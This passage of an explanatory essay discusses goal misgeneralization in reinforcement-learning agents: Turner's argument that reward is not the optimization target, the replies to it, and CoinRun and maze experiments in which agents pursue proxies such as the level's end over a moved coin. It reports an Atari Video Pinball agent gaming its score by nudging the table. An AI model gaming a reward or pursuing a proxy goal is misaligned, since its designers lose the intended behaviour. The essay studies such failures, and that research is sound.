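The same thing can happen in an actor-critic agent. An actor can learn from an estimate of how much better an action turned out than expected, and this estimate often includes the critic's value for the next state. If the critic overvalues walls, the actor can therefore learn to approach them.

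### Turner's argument and the replies

In the 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target", the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that trained agents will generally not make reward their main goal. In Turner's account, reward is a signal that changes the network's weights. If someone presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever led the robot to recognise rubbish and carry it, but doesn't automatically give the robot an interest in the button. Turner uses "reward optimizer" only for an agent that would reliably choose the reward if it had to choose between getting the reward and completing the task.

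One objection is that training favours whatever gets more reward, so it should favour agents that act to get reward. Turner replies that training equally favours anything that goes along with reward. If the goal is always the only red object, selecting agents for reward also selects them for reaching red objects. Similarly, weights that track only the coin have no advantage over weights that track the wall until the coin and the wall are in different places. Critics answer that in practice the reward and the intended task nearly always differ a little, and that an agent that tracks the reward will do better wherever they do. This is correct, but only for differences the agent meets in training.

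The essay was about methods that adjust a policy directly, such as PPO. When a commenter described deep reinforcement learning as gradient descent towards policies with more reward, Turner replied that this fits simple policy-gradient methods but not DQN. DQN reduces its prediction errors on the experiences in its replay buffer. Those experiences depend on the agent's behaviour, which depends on its earlier updates, so an agent used to getting raspberries with a reward of 1 may never find out that a blueberry at the end of a maze is worth 100.

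Others think value-based agents come closer to maximising reward. The online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* starts from a claim by the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Seth Herd replies that some agents optimise reward, namely those that choose actions by the highest estimated sum of future rewards and estimate those rewards fairly accurately. Herd has in mind agents that plan with a model of the world. DQN always chooses actions this way, but its estimates are fairly accurate only near its training data.

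Planning would help in the corridor. An agent that knew the reward rule and could simulate reaching the wall would see that no reward follows, so it could reject the wall without going there. DQN can check its estimate only by acting on it and then updating its weights.

Another reply in the same discussion uses a choice between two levers. A simple network with no input learns that the left lever gives a reward, and then training stops. If the rewards are later swapped, the network keeps choosing left. But if the rewards swap repeatedly during training, a network with a memory that receives its past rewards as input can learn to switch levers after, say, five failures. It will then do so even with its weights frozen. The reply concludes that a training method that doesn't itself plan can still produce an agent that adapts its behaviour to reward.

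DQN is like the simple network, with no reward input and only a quarter of a second of history. Agent57, which has a memory and receives its previous reward, could in principle learn to switch, but having this information doesn't guarantee that it will. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent trained by reinforcement learning to visit coloured spheres in the right order, accompanied by an expert bot that did so. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following the bot and collecting penalties, even though the agent's observations included its past reward.

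Both sides are therefore partly right about DQN. Unlike a PPO actor, it chooses actions using a number that training pushes towards the true return. Where that number is accurate, the agent will take reward over the intended task. The *Video Pinball* agent, for example, scored without really playing pinball, by nudging the table and leaving the flippers alone. But it learned to do this in training, so it doesn't show that a Q-learning agent seeks reward where the cues it learned no longer predict reward.

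### Agents that ignore a moved coin

Langosco and colleagues tested a close version of the coin-and-wall example on real networks. They used PPO to train agents on CoinRun levels where the coin was always beside the end wall. In the test levels, the coin, which gave a reward of 10, was in a random reachable place. The agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding enemies and obstacles as competently as before. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for something other than the intended goal.

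An agent running to the right will hit some coins by accident, so success rates need a baseline. Langosco and colleagues estimated one by making the coin invisible. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with V-MPO, another method that trains a policy alongside a value estimate, and found that their agents earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similarly trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The paper suggests that even this small difference may arise because the trained agent is better at avoiding monsters and lava.

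The critic had misgeneralized as well. Langosco and colleagues compared its estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. This critic was even less sensitive to the coin than the one in the linear example, where the coin accounts for a fifth of the value. Hilton and colleagues' CoinRun critic, also trained with PPO, had a feature that responded to coins and usually raised its estimate. They used a different version of the game, but critics trained on the same reward seem to be able to rely on quite different cues.

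Goal misgeneralization fell sharply when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels. Shah and colleagues found that varying its position within the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to find it anywhere. The linear example suggests why so little variety might be enough. With replay, six examples showing either the coin or the wall without the other are enough to make the coin worth more than the wall. At a rate of 2%, six such examples appear in about 300. A deep network would need many more, but it also gets a training signal from every such level.

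That small share may still not be enough, because ignoring it lowers the average return so little. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and pursuing the proxy lowers the return in only a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels, then some policy that pursues the proxy perfectly comes within $\alpha$ of the best possible average return. If the proxy fails in 1% of training levels, such a policy loses at most 0.01 of average return in training, but it may lose nearly all the available return in a test made up of levels where the proxy fails.

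The theorem concerns the training objective, not the learning algorithm, so it covers a Q-learning agent whose average return is near the maximum. It shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. The proposed remedy is to have an adversary choose the levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. An agent that ignores the coin then meets more and more levels where ignoring it lowers the return. In grid-world experiments, current methods of this kind were more resistant to goal misgeneralization than training on a fixed mix of levels, though they did not always prevent it.

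### Which proxy the agent learns

Langosco and colleagues found other proxies in maze games, again with PPO. An agent trained to reach cheese that was always in the top right corner later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Other agents needed keys to open chests but earned reward only for the chests, and they trained in mazes where keys were scarce. In mazes with more keys than chests, they went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Picking up a key leads to reward when there are chests left to open, but the agents kept pursuing this proxy after it had stopped being useful.

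In another maze, the agent had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour rather than shape.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite, that shape usually mattered more than colour. They trained PPO agents to reach objects such as a red cross in small mazes, some on one object and some on two in succession. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest. Which feature matters more evidently depends on the particular shapes, colours and network, much as it depended on the size of the features in the linear example.

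Their study also tests whether an agent's choices in new situations are consistent enough to count as preferences. They tested each of 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, running 100 episodes per pair in mazes that contained both objects. They then scored each object for each agent, as in chess ratings, so that a 1-point lead means the agent should choose that object about 73% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often for 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Guessing would give about 50%, and training had not required consistent choices.

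Brown and Young model how these preferences form. In the simplest version of their model, training on an object with features $\phi$ changes a set of preference weights $w$ to

$$w' = w + \frac{v - \phi\cdot w}{\lVert\phi\rVert^2}\,\phi$$

where $v$ is the value that training drives the object towards. With $\phi = (1, 2)$, $v = 10$ and starting weights of zero, this gives 2 and 4, the same as Q-learning in the coin-and-wall example. The formula also implies that a feature which already has a high value leaves less for a new one to gain, and their agents showed this effect. The order of training mattered less overall. A version of the model that ignored order predicted the agents' choices nearly as well.

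The match with the linear Q-learner is suggestive, but both models are simple. Brown and Young used only PPO, trained each agent once, and list DQN as important future work.

Q-learning may produce the same result, because no method of predicting return can distinguish the coin from the wall if they always appear together. Langosco and colleagues' critic learned from returns and came to value the end of the level. But an agent has to play well before it can competently pursue the wrong goal, and Q-learning agents have struggled on Procgen. EDE, the best of those discussed earlier, barely learned CoinRun, so a Q-learning agent tested with the coin moved might fall into a pit instead of reaching the end of the level.

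### Pursuit and incoherent failure

Shah and colleagues illustrate the difference between lacking ability and pursuing a different goal with the agent that followed the bot between spheres. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing sensible. When they gave it the misleading bot, it crossed a world full of obstacles to reach the wrong spheres. It ended with a large negative reward, whereas standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. To attribute a failure to a different goal, they also require that the agent could do the intended task in the new setting, for example after a little extra training.

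Langosco and colleagues tried to measure whether an agent was pursuing a goal. They compared how probable its path through a small grid world would be for an agent heading for some goal and for an arbitrary policy with no goal. A path to the place where the goal used to be was about 8 million times more probable under the goal-directed explanation. They estimated a probability of only about 7% that a policy was goal-directed when it had memorised one route and moved at random if it started elsewhere. The calculation needs a list of possible goals and quickly becomes impractical in larger games.

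Simpler observations can also help distinguish an agent that pursues the wall from one that fails incoherently. An agent that pursues the wall should reach it from starting points and in layouts it has never seen. It should follow the wall if someone moves it, take a shortcut if one opens, and pass up a nearer coin to get there. If the experimenter rescores its play as though reaching the wall gave a reward of 10, it should score nearly as well as an agent trained on that reward. An agent that fails incoherently gets stuck, repeats moves that suited the old layout, or scores badly under every reasonable choice of reward.

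Moving the wall helps distinguish between proxies that would all make the agent run to the right. Langosco and colleagues' agent ran through a permeable wall and kept going, so the actor had probably learned to go right rather than to reach the wall.

By these standards, most of the failures on altered Atari games look incoherent. DQN scored nothing in *Freeway* once the cars stopped, and it is hard to name a goal it was achieving instead. The same is true of *Breakout* with a red paddle and ball. In *Pong*, the agent probably still moved its paddle purposefully but to the wrong place, as one would expect if it were following a false cue to the ball's position.

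To test whether a Q-learning agent has learned the wrong goal, an experimenter could take one that has mastered CoinRun with the coin at the end of the level, then move the coin, make the end wall permeable and record the Q-values at each step. If the agent had learned values like those of Langosco and colleagues' critic, it should run past the coin, as their PPO agents did. But because it chooses actions using its own values, it should then stay at the wall or turn back after passing through it.
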